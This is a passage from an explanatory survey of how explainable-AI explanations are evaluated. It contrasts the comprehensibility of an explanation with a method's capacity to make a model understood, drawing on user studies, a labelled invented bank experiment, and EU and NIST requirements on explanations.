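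### Goodness and satisfaction

Some of the best-known questionnaires in explainable AI come from Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, who distinguish the goodness of an explanation from the user's satisfaction with it. As Fahland, Fournier and colleagues (2024) summarise the distinction in *How well can a large language model explain business processes*, goodness is a quality of the explanation itself, which evaluators check with yes-or-no questions about its correctness, comprehensiveness, coherence and usefulness. Satisfaction is the extent to which users feel they understand the AI system or process well enough.

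The goodness checklist and the satisfaction scale each have an item about understanding the model. The checklist item asks whether the explanation helps the person understand how the software works, and the scale item asks users whether, from the explanation, they understand how it works. Neither asks whether the reader could follow the explanation, so these items don't separate understanding an explanation from understanding a model. They differ mainly in who answers and when, since the checklist is for researchers and designers, and the scale is for people who have used the system.

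### A comprehensibility scale that confused its judges

Fahland and colleagues built software that gives GPT-4 information about a business process and asks it to explain a problem, such as why pizzas arrive late. They developed their own questionnaire to measure what people thought of the explanations, based on six qualities that they took from earlier research and put in two groups. Fidelity covered completeness, soundness and *causability* (whether the explanation gives the reasons for what happened). Interpretability covered clarity, compactness and comprehensibility.

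The meaning of comprehensibility shifts within the paper. Fahland and colleagues equate it with Vilone and Longo's "understandability", which is a method's capacity to make a model understandable. They also relate it to how well people understand the explanation. But they formally define it as the explanation's fit with the reader's own view of the problem and of what to do about it. An applicant who wrongly believes that the bank looks only at income could understand the two-part rule easily and still give it a low rating because it conflicts with that belief.

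Before using the questionnaire, the researchers checked whether other people could tell apart the qualities it was meant to measure. They wrote five statements for each of the six qualities, and five each for curiosity and trust, which they expected to influence the ratings. Fifteen judges, five in each of three rounds, sorted the 40 statements into the eight categories, and the researchers reworded unclear statements as they went. The *hit ratio* is the share of placements that matched the intended category, which would be about 0.13 if the judges sorted at random.

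The final hit ratio for the three best statements in each category was 0.96 for curiosity and trust, between 0.68 and 0.82 for five of the other qualities, and only 0.47 for comprehensibility. Judges put one of the comprehensibility statements under clarity more often than under comprehensibility, but Fahland and colleagues kept it because its wording matched their definition perfectly. This suggests that the problem lay partly in the definition, which combines agreement with the reader's beliefs and knowing what to do next. Participants' ratings of the three comprehensibility statements tended to rise and fall together, so the statements had something in common, but it is unclear what.

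#### The trade-off between fidelity and interpretability

Forty-nine people then completed the questionnaire, and the main analysis used 47 of their responses. They read about three business processes. For each one, they saw a correct explanation by the researchers and one by GPT-4, and rated GPT-4's from 1 to 7 on 24 statements. About half the participants saw explanations that GPT-4 had written with an extra kind of information. The table shows the average ratings without and with that information.

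| Process | Extra information | Fidelity | Interpretability | Comprehensibility alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza delivery | Order of the steps | 3.86 → 4.44 | 4.16 → 3.98 | 3.71 → 4.08 |
| Parking fines | Which steps affect the timing of others | 3.23 → 3.71 | 3.63 → 2.56 | 3.41 → 2.53 |
| Loan approval | Which steps affect the timing of others | 3.62 → 4.05 | 3.25 → 3.31 | 3.31 → 3.48 |

Fahland and colleagues conclude that the extra information made explanations seem more faithful but less interpretable, but the evidence for this is weak. Of the six differences in fidelity and interpretability, only the drop in interpretability for parking fines was statistically significant by itself. The researchers report significant results for all three processes after accounting for trust and curiosity. But those tests assess the combined influence of trust, curiosity and the extra information,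 and trust had a strong influence of its own. The paper is also inconsistent about which group received the extra information on parking fines. The table here follows the paper's list of groups, which is the version that fits its conclusion.

Participants rated comprehensibility higher with the extra information for both pizza delivery and loan approval, which again doesn't fit the supposed trade-off, although these differences may be due to chance. For pizza delivery, the interpretability average fell because the ratings for clarity and compactness fell. Someone who read only that average would wrongly conclude that participants had found the explanations less comprehensible.

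The ratings are also weak evidence of how well GPT-4's explanations would work on their own. Participants saw the correct explanation next to GPT-4's, which probably made GPT-4's easier to follow, and nobody tested what they had understood. The explanations described business processes, so the study does not measure how well people understood an AI model.

### Two kinds of understanding in healthcare studies

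*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* covers 82 studies in which people, most of them with medical training, evaluated explanations from working AI systems. The reviewers classified each measure by what it assessed, not by the name the study gave it. They started with one category for understanding but, based on the evidence, split it into *understanding explanation* and *understanding model behaviour*. According to the review's table of properties, 18 studies measured the first and 24 measured the second, including 12 that measured both.

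| What the study measured | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Understanding of the explanation only | 6 |
| Understanding of the model only | 12 |
| Both | 12 |
| Understanding of the system in general only | 3 |
| No kind of understanding | 49 |

Half of the studies that measured understanding of the model did not measure understanding of the explanation. If participants in such a study fail to understand the model, the researchers cannot tell whether the explanation was hard to read or lacked information the participants needed.

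In a study of cancer diagnosis, Morais and colleagues asked medical experts to name the three factors that had most influenced a diagnosis and to explain the AI system's result themselves. Most of the experts found the charts easy to interpret and could identify the major and minor factors, but their main criticism was that the methods did not really explain the system. The reviewers conclude that understanding the explanation cannot substitute for understanding the model.

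#### Questions that mix the two

The review also lists the questions each study used. Some clearly fit one category, but others could belong to either category or to neither.

| Statement that participants rated | Category in the review | What agreement could mean |
|---|---|---|
| "The scatterplot with all patients is easy to interpret" | Understanding explanation, and also mental effort | The chart is easy to read |
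| "I understand how the AI system made the above assessment for Cardiomegaly" | Understanding explanation | The reader feels that they understand the model's decision about an enlarged heart |
| "The explanation of the prediction is clear and reasonable" | Understanding explanation, and also agreement with expectations | The explanation is easy to follow, or it matches the doctor's own opinion |
| "The model outcomes are clear and understandable" | Understanding model behaviour | The reader knows what the model predicted, but perhaps not why |

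The second statement is about how the model reached its assessment, so it would fit better under understanding of the model. The third combines two questions, so a doctor who finds an explanation clear but medically absurd has no good way to answer it.

Morais and colleagues also used a question of this kind, asking whether the explanation was comprehensible and had helped the person understand how the system arrived at its diagnosis. The experts who found the charts easy to read but did not feel that they understood the system would have had to answer yes to one half and no to the other. The study's separate question about the three most influential factors avoids this problem, because it has a correct answer that readers can find in the explanation.

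#### How the studies collected their answers

Seventeen of the 33 studies that measured some kind of understanding relied entirely on participants' self-reports. The reviewers found only two, including Sivaprasad's study of decision trees, that used questionnaires to test people's mental models. They call this surprising because people tend to overestimate their own understanding.

Many of the studies were also small. Of the 41 that used only quantitative methods, 21 had 16 or fewer participants, which the reviewers consider too few for meaningful conclusions. Most studies used questions written for that study, and almost none reused questions from an earlier one. A rating of 4 out of 5 for "understanding" in one hospital may therefore not be comparable to a 4 in another.

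Simone Stumpf, who worked with Kulesza on the music recommender experiment, makes a similar complaint about technical measures. In her talk "Why are so many studies measuring XAI wrong?", recorded in the seminar report *Explainability in Focus*, she observes that researchers describe these measures in different terms and calculate them in different ways. She also recalls that one of the original aims of explainable AI, in 2016, was to increase people's understanding of the AI. A questionnaire that covers only whether a chart is easy to read does not test whether the chart meets that aim.

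### What a rating can establish

Ratings are good evidence of things only the reader can report, such as how much effort an explanation took or whether it was frustrating. Five of the healthcare studies used the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about effort and frustration. If most of the bank's applicants said its letters were confusing, the bank would have a reason to rewrite them, even if those applicants could answer questions about the content.

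The comprehensibility of an explanation also includes how quickly and correctly people grasp it, and ratings of ease don't measure either directly. Twelve of the 82 healthcare studies assessed speed, either by timing people or by asking for their impressions. Most of the twelve assessed the speed of a task such as making a diagnosis, which depends on much more than the time needed to read an explanation.

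Ratings are weaker evidence of a method's capacity because they don't measure how much an explanation improved anyone's understanding. Suppose the refused applicant and an experienced loan officer both read the sentence about $5,000, then strongly agree with "I understand how the bank decides". The loan officer is right but learned nothing from the sentence, while the applicant may have learned something but is wrong about how the bank treats people with little debt.

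The bank could ask both people to rate their understanding before and after they read the letter. The loan officer's rating would stay the same, correctly suggesting that the letter had taught them nothing. The applicant's rating would rise, but this could reflect a false belief as easily as a true one. Online participants in Chromik and colleagues' study, for example, lowered their ratings again after they saw their test results.

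More careful construction makes a questionnaire more consistent but does not solve this problem. One example is *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, which measures how well people understand a model's inputs. Its developers interviewed six experts, held two focus groups and ran a pilot study with 89 people, then collected 240 ratings for each of nine inputs, such as credit score and body mass index. Factor analysis, a statistical technique, confirmed that the questionnaire's items formed the two groups the developers had intended.

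This is good evidence that the items in each group measure something in common. Fahland and colleagues' judges had reason to doubt that this was true of comprehensibility. But the developers define understanding as grasping a concept well enough to explain it to another person, and people using the scale only rate how far they agree with statements. Factor analysis cannot show whether someone who scores highly on "credit score" could explain credit scores to a friend. To find that out, the developers would have to compare people's ratings with their explanations.

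### How much people value comprehensibility

Other surveys ask how important comprehensibility is compared with other qualities, rather than asking people to rate an explanation. Liao and colleagues surveyed 35 experts in explainable AI and 32 crowd workers who owned financial assets. Participants imagined an AI system and several reasons for wanting explanations from it, then rated the importance of twelve qualities from 1 to 5 for each reason. Each expert considered one of five systems, for purposes such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and the choice of system made no significant difference to the ratings. The crowd workers first completed a training exercise that taught them what the qualities meant, then all considered a system that gives investment advice.

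The table shows the average importance of comprehensibility and fidelity.

| Reason for wanting an explanation | Comprehensibility: experts | Comprehensibility: crowd workers | Fidelity: experts | Fidelity: crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging what the AI system can do | 4.20 | 4.28 | 4.09 | 4.12 |
| Learning about the subject | 4.14 | 4.25 | 4.20 | 4.28 |
| Making a decision with the system's help | 3.97 | 4.19 | 4.14 | 4.31 |
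| Improving the model | 3.94 | (not asked) | 4.61 | (not asked) |
| Adjusting how the system behaves | 3.63 | 3.81 | 4.26 | 4.38 |
| Auditing the model | 3.49 | 3.72 | 4.54 | 4.78 |

Both groups considered comprehensibility most important for judging what a system can do, and least important for auditing it. The experts' comments suggest that this depends on how much time the user has. One thought comprehensibility could be lower for adjusting a system, because the user "has time to stop and think for a while". Another thought that leaving out some details might help people who were new to a system.

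Of the twelve qualities, completeness comes closest to the capacity of a method, though the match is not exact. Liao and colleagues define it partly as whether an explanation helps people understand many of the system's recommendations. When they combined the two groups' ratings, completeness ranked third of the twelve for auditing but eleventh for judging what a system can do. This fits the bank's case, in which an auditor needs the full rule and may be willing to spend longer reading it. An evaluator who gave comprehensibility the same weight for every purpose would undervalue the full rule for auditors.

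The differences between uses are plausible, but the exact figures are less reliable. Liao and colleagues point out that their samples were small and that people's opinions may not match their behaviour. A person who says fidelity matters most when auditing a model may still prefer a clear but inaccurate explanation when shown one.

*"Good" XAI Design*, a study from Georgia Tech, examined how 87 end-users responded to recommended qualities of explanations in everyday situations. They valued comprehensibility most. *Contrastivity*, which is how well an explanation shows why one outcome occurred instead of another, may have had a negative effect overall, although researchers often recommend it.

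The crowd workers surveyed by Liao and colleagues ranked comprehensibility only fifth of twelve qualities across all uses, behind fidelity, communicating the system's uncertainty, openness about the explanation's limits, and consistency between similar cases. The two results don't necessarily conflict. Someone using an AI system in everyday life may have little time for an explanation, while an investor who imagines auditing a system has a reason to put accuracy first. A quality's rank also depends on which other qualities are on the list.

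Such rankings also don't show why people value comprehensibility. Some may want explanations that are quick to read, while others may expect a clear explanation to teach them how the system works. The sentence about $5,000 would satisfy the first group, but the second would be disappointed if they learned what it leaves out.

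## How to evaluate explanations and methods separately

Suppose the bank must choose between two programs that explain its loan decisions, and gives each a single score for comprehensibility. One program extracts the full two-part rule but draws it as a crowded chart. The other calculates attribution scores and turns them into friendly, persuasive text. If the score reflects how easily applicants followed what they saw, the bank will probably reject the first program, even though its method is more informative and only its chart needed improving. The bank will rate the second program's method highly because the text is easy to follow, even if applicants learn little from it about how the bank decides.

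A single score from a simulation test can mislead the bank in a different way. Applicants may predict badly because the letter, though clear, left out the role of debt. The bank might then pay someone to reword the letter, which would not help.

Comparing scores from different studies makes the problem worse. One team may report that people answered 80% of questions about a chart correctly, and another that people predicted a model's decisions correctly 80% of the time. If the second team's model refuses 80% of applicants, someone who had seen no explanation could match that score by always answering "refused". Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022), in *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*, examined fifteen literature surveys and found that existing criteria focus on one method at a time, which leaves no obvious way to compare methods. They suggest using *appropriate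 trust*, roughly, trust that matches how good the model is. That would put methods on a common scale, but it would not separate a method from its presentation, because a badly drawn chart can also make people trust a model too much or too little.

### Testing an explanation system in parts

In *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, Kacper Sokol and Julia Vogt argue for testing the parts of an explanation system separately, because a test of the whole system may not show which part caused its success or failure. They divide the system into the technical parts that extract information from a model, the charts or text that readers see, and the communication between system and reader.

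Sokol and Vogt would test the technical parts mainly with computed measures, such as the correctness of the information. They would test the presentation and communication by studying people in the setting where the system will operate. Keeping the results separate also shows which kind of failure occurred. They consider an explanation dangerous if it is effective but incorrect, and a wasted effort if it is correct but ineffective. By this standard, the bank's false statement "approval requires an income of $50,000" would be dangerous, and presenting its full rule in an unreadable chart would be a wasted effort.

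They also expect separate testing to save work. Researchers have already tested counterfactual explanations with people, so in their view a new algorithm for producing counterfactuals needs only computed tests. They would reserve studies with people for new types of explanation and new ways of presenting or communicating them. Over time, researchers could build a library of tested parts.

This saving is doubtful if the aim is to measure how well a method can help people understand a model. Two counterfactual algorithms might produce equally clear and correct explanations for the refused applicant, one about income and the other about debt. Earlier studies of counterfactuals cannot show which algorithm would help the bank's applicants learn more. Sokol and Vogt themselves warn that results from user studies may not apply to other uses.

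Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues (2023) divide the process into four stages in *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI*. They analysed 29 papers and sorted the measures they found by the stage each one assesses. The bank examples are added here for illustration.

| Stage | What it covers | Example at the bank | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | How the method selects causes | The program tries different incomes to see when the decision changes | Whether repeated runs produce the same procedure |
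| Abstraction | The selected causes, whatever form they will take | A threshold of $50,000 and a shortfall of $5,000 | Whether these figures match the model's behaviour |
| Format | The form in which the causes appear | A sentence or a bar chart | How much of the chart's ink represents the most important inputs |
| Communication | The reader's interaction with the finished explanation | The applicant reads the letter and asks about it | Time taken, or answers to a questionnaire |

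They separated abstraction from format because some measures work only with certain formats. For example, BLEU, a measure of translation quality, can be used to grade text but not a chart. In their scheme, each measure applies to one stage, but a property can have measures at several stages. If participants have little time, an evaluator can compute some measures from the content and ask participants only about things that readers alone can report.

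Dividing the process into stages does not fully separate comprehensibility from capacity. An evaluator can observe either one directly only by involving readers, so both belong to the communication stage. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues also combine them in their definition of understanding, which covers interpreting the explanation, interpreting the prediction and forming a mental model that fits the system. The healthcare review, which used similar stages, had to split understanding into two categories.

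Speith and Langer proposed another division in 2023. As Sokol and Vogt summarise it, evaluators can examine the information that a method produces, the understanding that users gain, or the goals that the explanation should serve. Suppose the bank has recorded the refused applicant's debt as $12,000 when it is $8,000. The sentence about $5,000 correctly describes what the model did with the recorded data, and the applicant understands it. But the applicant cannot use it to contest the decision, because it does not indicate that the bank has the wrong figure for debt. An evaluator who examined only information and understanding would miss this failure.

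### Parts that work separately but fail together

Separate tests can miss faults that appear only when the parts are combined. The bank's program might correctly extract both income thresholds, while its letter template is easy to understand but has room for only one. Everyone would then receive a letter stating that "approval requires an income of $50,000". That is false for people with little debt, even though the extraction and the template would each pass their tests.

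Sokol and Vogt account for such faults by recommending tests at several levels, as in software engineering. Engineers test each component alone (unit tests), then groups of components (integration tests), then the whole application (system tests), and finally whether it meets users' needs (acceptance tests). An integration test that compared the bank's finished letters with the model's behaviour would reveal the missing threshold.

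The reply is good, but it limits how much work separate testing can save, because evaluators still have to test the whole system with readers to measure a method's capacity. The separate tests help them find out why the result was good or bad.

*An Ontology-Enabled Approach For User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* (2024) describes MetaExplainer, an explanation system that works in stages and is evaluated at each stage so that errors can be traced to their causes. The paper notes that an overall evaluation of the finished explanations would also help, and suggests small user studies and checks on how well an explanation addresses the user's question. Good scores at every stage would not make these tests unnecessary.

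Researchers can also study how the parts influence one another. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues mapped likely influences between properties. For example, a larger explanation tends to be more complete but may be harder to understand, possibly because it takes more mental effort. A method that explains similar cases in similar ways should make the model's behaviour easier to learn. They took some connections from earlier research and inferred others from the definitions, so the map is a set of hypotheses for now. They propose testing these connections with *structural equation modelling*, a statistical technique for estimating how several measured quantities affect one another.

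### An invented experiment with two methods and two presentations

An evaluator can separate the effect of the method from that of the presentation by testing every method with every presentation. The following experiment and its results are invented.

A bank wants to compare feature attribution with a method that extracts rules from its loan model. It presents each method's output as a chart and as text, with the same information in both, and randomly assigns each participant to one of the four combinations.

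Participants study explanations of several decisions and then take two tests. In the first, they answer questions about the explanations, which they can still see. People given attributions might have to find the input with the lowest score, and those given rules might have to find the income threshold for applicants with high debt. The researchers mark these answers against the explanation. For the second, they take the explanations away and ask everyone to predict the model's decisions on the same new applicants. They mark these predictions against the model's actual decisions.

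| Method | Presentation | Correct answers about the explanation | Correct predictions of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Chart | 60% | 55% |
| Attribution | Text | 85% | 57% |
| Rules | Chart | 62% | 74% |
| Rules | Text | 83% | 76% |

The researchers average over the two methods to find the effect of presentation on the explanation questions. The average is (85 + 83)/2 = 84 for text and (60 + 62)/2 = 61 for charts, a difference of 23 percentage points. They average over the two presentations to find the effect of the method, which is 0 because attribution and rules both average 72.5. The same calculations for the predictions give the other column of this table.

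| Change | Effect on answers about the explanation | Effect on predictions of the model |
|---|---|---|
| From chart to text | +23 | +2 |
| From attribution to rules | 0 | +19 |

The bank should therefore choose rules and present them as text. It might easily have chosen differently if each method had come with its own display, as is often the case in commercial products. If the bank had tested only attribution as text and rules as a chart, and averaged each method's two test scores, attribution would have scored higher, 71 to 68. Yet its readers would have predicted the model's decisions less accurately, with 57% correct compared with 74% for rules.

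#### What the numbers leave open

The results show that rules have a greater capacity than attribution for these readers and this model, but they don't show whether either method helps. To find out, the bank needs a fifth group that sees the decisions without explanations. If this group predicted 50% of decisions correctly, attribution would have raised accuracy by 6 percentage points and rules by 25. If it predicted 60% correctly, attribution would have lowered accuracy by 4 points, while rules would have raised it by 15.

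The zero in the table could mean that rules and attribution are equally easy to understand, or that the questions about rules were easier. The researchers had to ask different questions about the two methods because the methods produce different content. This problem does not affect the comparison between charts and text, where people who saw the same content answered the same questions, or the comparison of predictions, where every group took the same test.

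Text improved answers about the rules by 21 points but predictions by only 2, which is odd because people who misread a rule should apply it badly. Perhaps the questions covered details that rarely affected a decision, and readers of the chart still picked up the main thresholds. In a real experiment, researchers would have to look at individual answers to find out.

Suppose each group has 50 people, and scores within a group have a standard deviation of 20 points. Each effect in the table then has a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 points. The effects of 23 and 19 points are clear, but the effect of 2 points could be due to chance.

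Testing all four combinations also helps to detect parts that fail when combined. Suppose people who saw the rules as a chart had predicted only 55% of decisions correctly instead of 74%. Rules would lead attribution by 19 points in text but not at all in charts. The average lead of 9.5 points would describe neither format, and the bank would need to know that the rules worked only as text. However, the difference between two leads is harder to measure than an average effect. Its margin of error in this example would be about 11 points, and the bank would need four times as many participants to halve it.

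The number of groups grows quickly too, since five methods with four presentations make twenty combinations. To reduce that number, an evaluator could first use computed tests to discard methods with low fidelity. Experiments that vary only the presentation, like the one with different layouts for sets of rules, need fewer groups, but their results may hold only for one kind of content. Some content also doesn't fit every format. A heatmap can have thousands of values, and any readable text would leave most of them out, so comparing the two would not test presentation alone.

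The bank also should not assume that text is always easier to use. Sokol and Vogt note that digital and analogue clocks show the same information, but a digital clock is better for reading the exact time and an analogue clock makes it easier to keep track of intervals. An auditor comparing many applicants might likewise do better with a chart than with text.

### What the law and official guidance require

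Lawmakers and public bodies use words such as "intelligible", "meaningful" and "comprehensible" in their requirements for AI systems. These words do not all refer to the same property, so a company needs to know which test would show that it has met each requirement.

#### The European Court's ruling on credit assessments

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on automated credit assessments in case C-203/22. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), the case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided it.

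The European Court ruled that a company in this position must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of their personal data the company used and how. Neither handing over the algorithm nor listing every step of the computation is enough.

The ruling mainly concerns whether the explanation of one decision is comprehensible. It also concerns fidelity, because the description has to match what the company did. It does not concern a method's average performance. If the bank's letters were clear to 95% of applicants, that would not help someone who received an incomprehensible one.

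The ruling requires more than clarity, so the sentence about $5,000 might fall short because it leaves out debt. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how much a change in their data would have altered the result, as a counterfactual does. The bank would probably be safer giving two counterfactuals, one for income and one for debt. The second would also show the applicant with the wrongly recorded debt that something was wrong.

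SmarterArticles doubts that the ruling will help people much and cites several 2026 research papers. In one, three researchers in Germany show that the most popular explanation methods cannot, for mathematical reasons, reveal whether a decision was wrong. So a person could understand an explanation completely and still not know whether to contest the decision.

#### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, gives people a further right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, this right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and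 the main elements of the decision.

This right also concerns whether an explanation of one decision is comprehensible. The explanation need not teach anyone how the model behaves in general. The bank could describe the system's role by telling the applicant that the model recommended a refusal and a loan officer accepted it. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, sets a higher standard in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), which holds that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. In Speith and Langer's scheme, enabling such challenges is a goal of the explanation, which an evaluator would have to test separately from its clarity.

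The right has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, but it is uncertain whether people can use it yet. It covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems, including those for classifying a system as high-risk, according to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The classification rules will not apply to Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, so some applicants may have to rely on the GDPR instead.

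#### NIST's "meaningful" principle

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "meaningful" more narrowly than the GDPR does. Its voluntary guidance, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), defines an explanation as meaningful if its intended recipients can understand it. This definition concerns how comprehensible the explanation is to a particular reader.

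NIST has a separate principle of "explanation accuracy", which corresponds to fidelity. The bank's sentence about $5,000 could satisfy both principles and still leave applicants unaware of the role of debt.

#### Article 13 of the AI Act

Article 13 comes closer to addressing a method's capacity to make a model understandable, although it protects a different group of readers. It concerns *deployers*, the organisations that use an AI system, such as a bank that uses one to assess loans. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, high-risk systems must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. An introductory passage of the Act, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds that deployers should be able to understand how the system works and its strengths and limitations. A quiz about the content of a chart would not test this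 understanding of the model.

The same article also requires instructions that are "comprehensible to deployers". This requirement applies to a document, and the bank could check it by asking staff what the instructions mean. Staff might explain the instructions correctly and still misjudge the system's output, so the two requirements need different tests. Article 13 does not clearly require a separate explanation method, since the instructions only have to describe a system's ability to explain its output "where applicable".

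*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 13 until 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. For AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. Companies that follow the EU's official standards are presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing with updates to October 2026, lists only one such published standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. The bodies still drafting the others could make Article 13 easier to apply by specifying one test for the instructions and another for how well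 staff can interpret the system's output.
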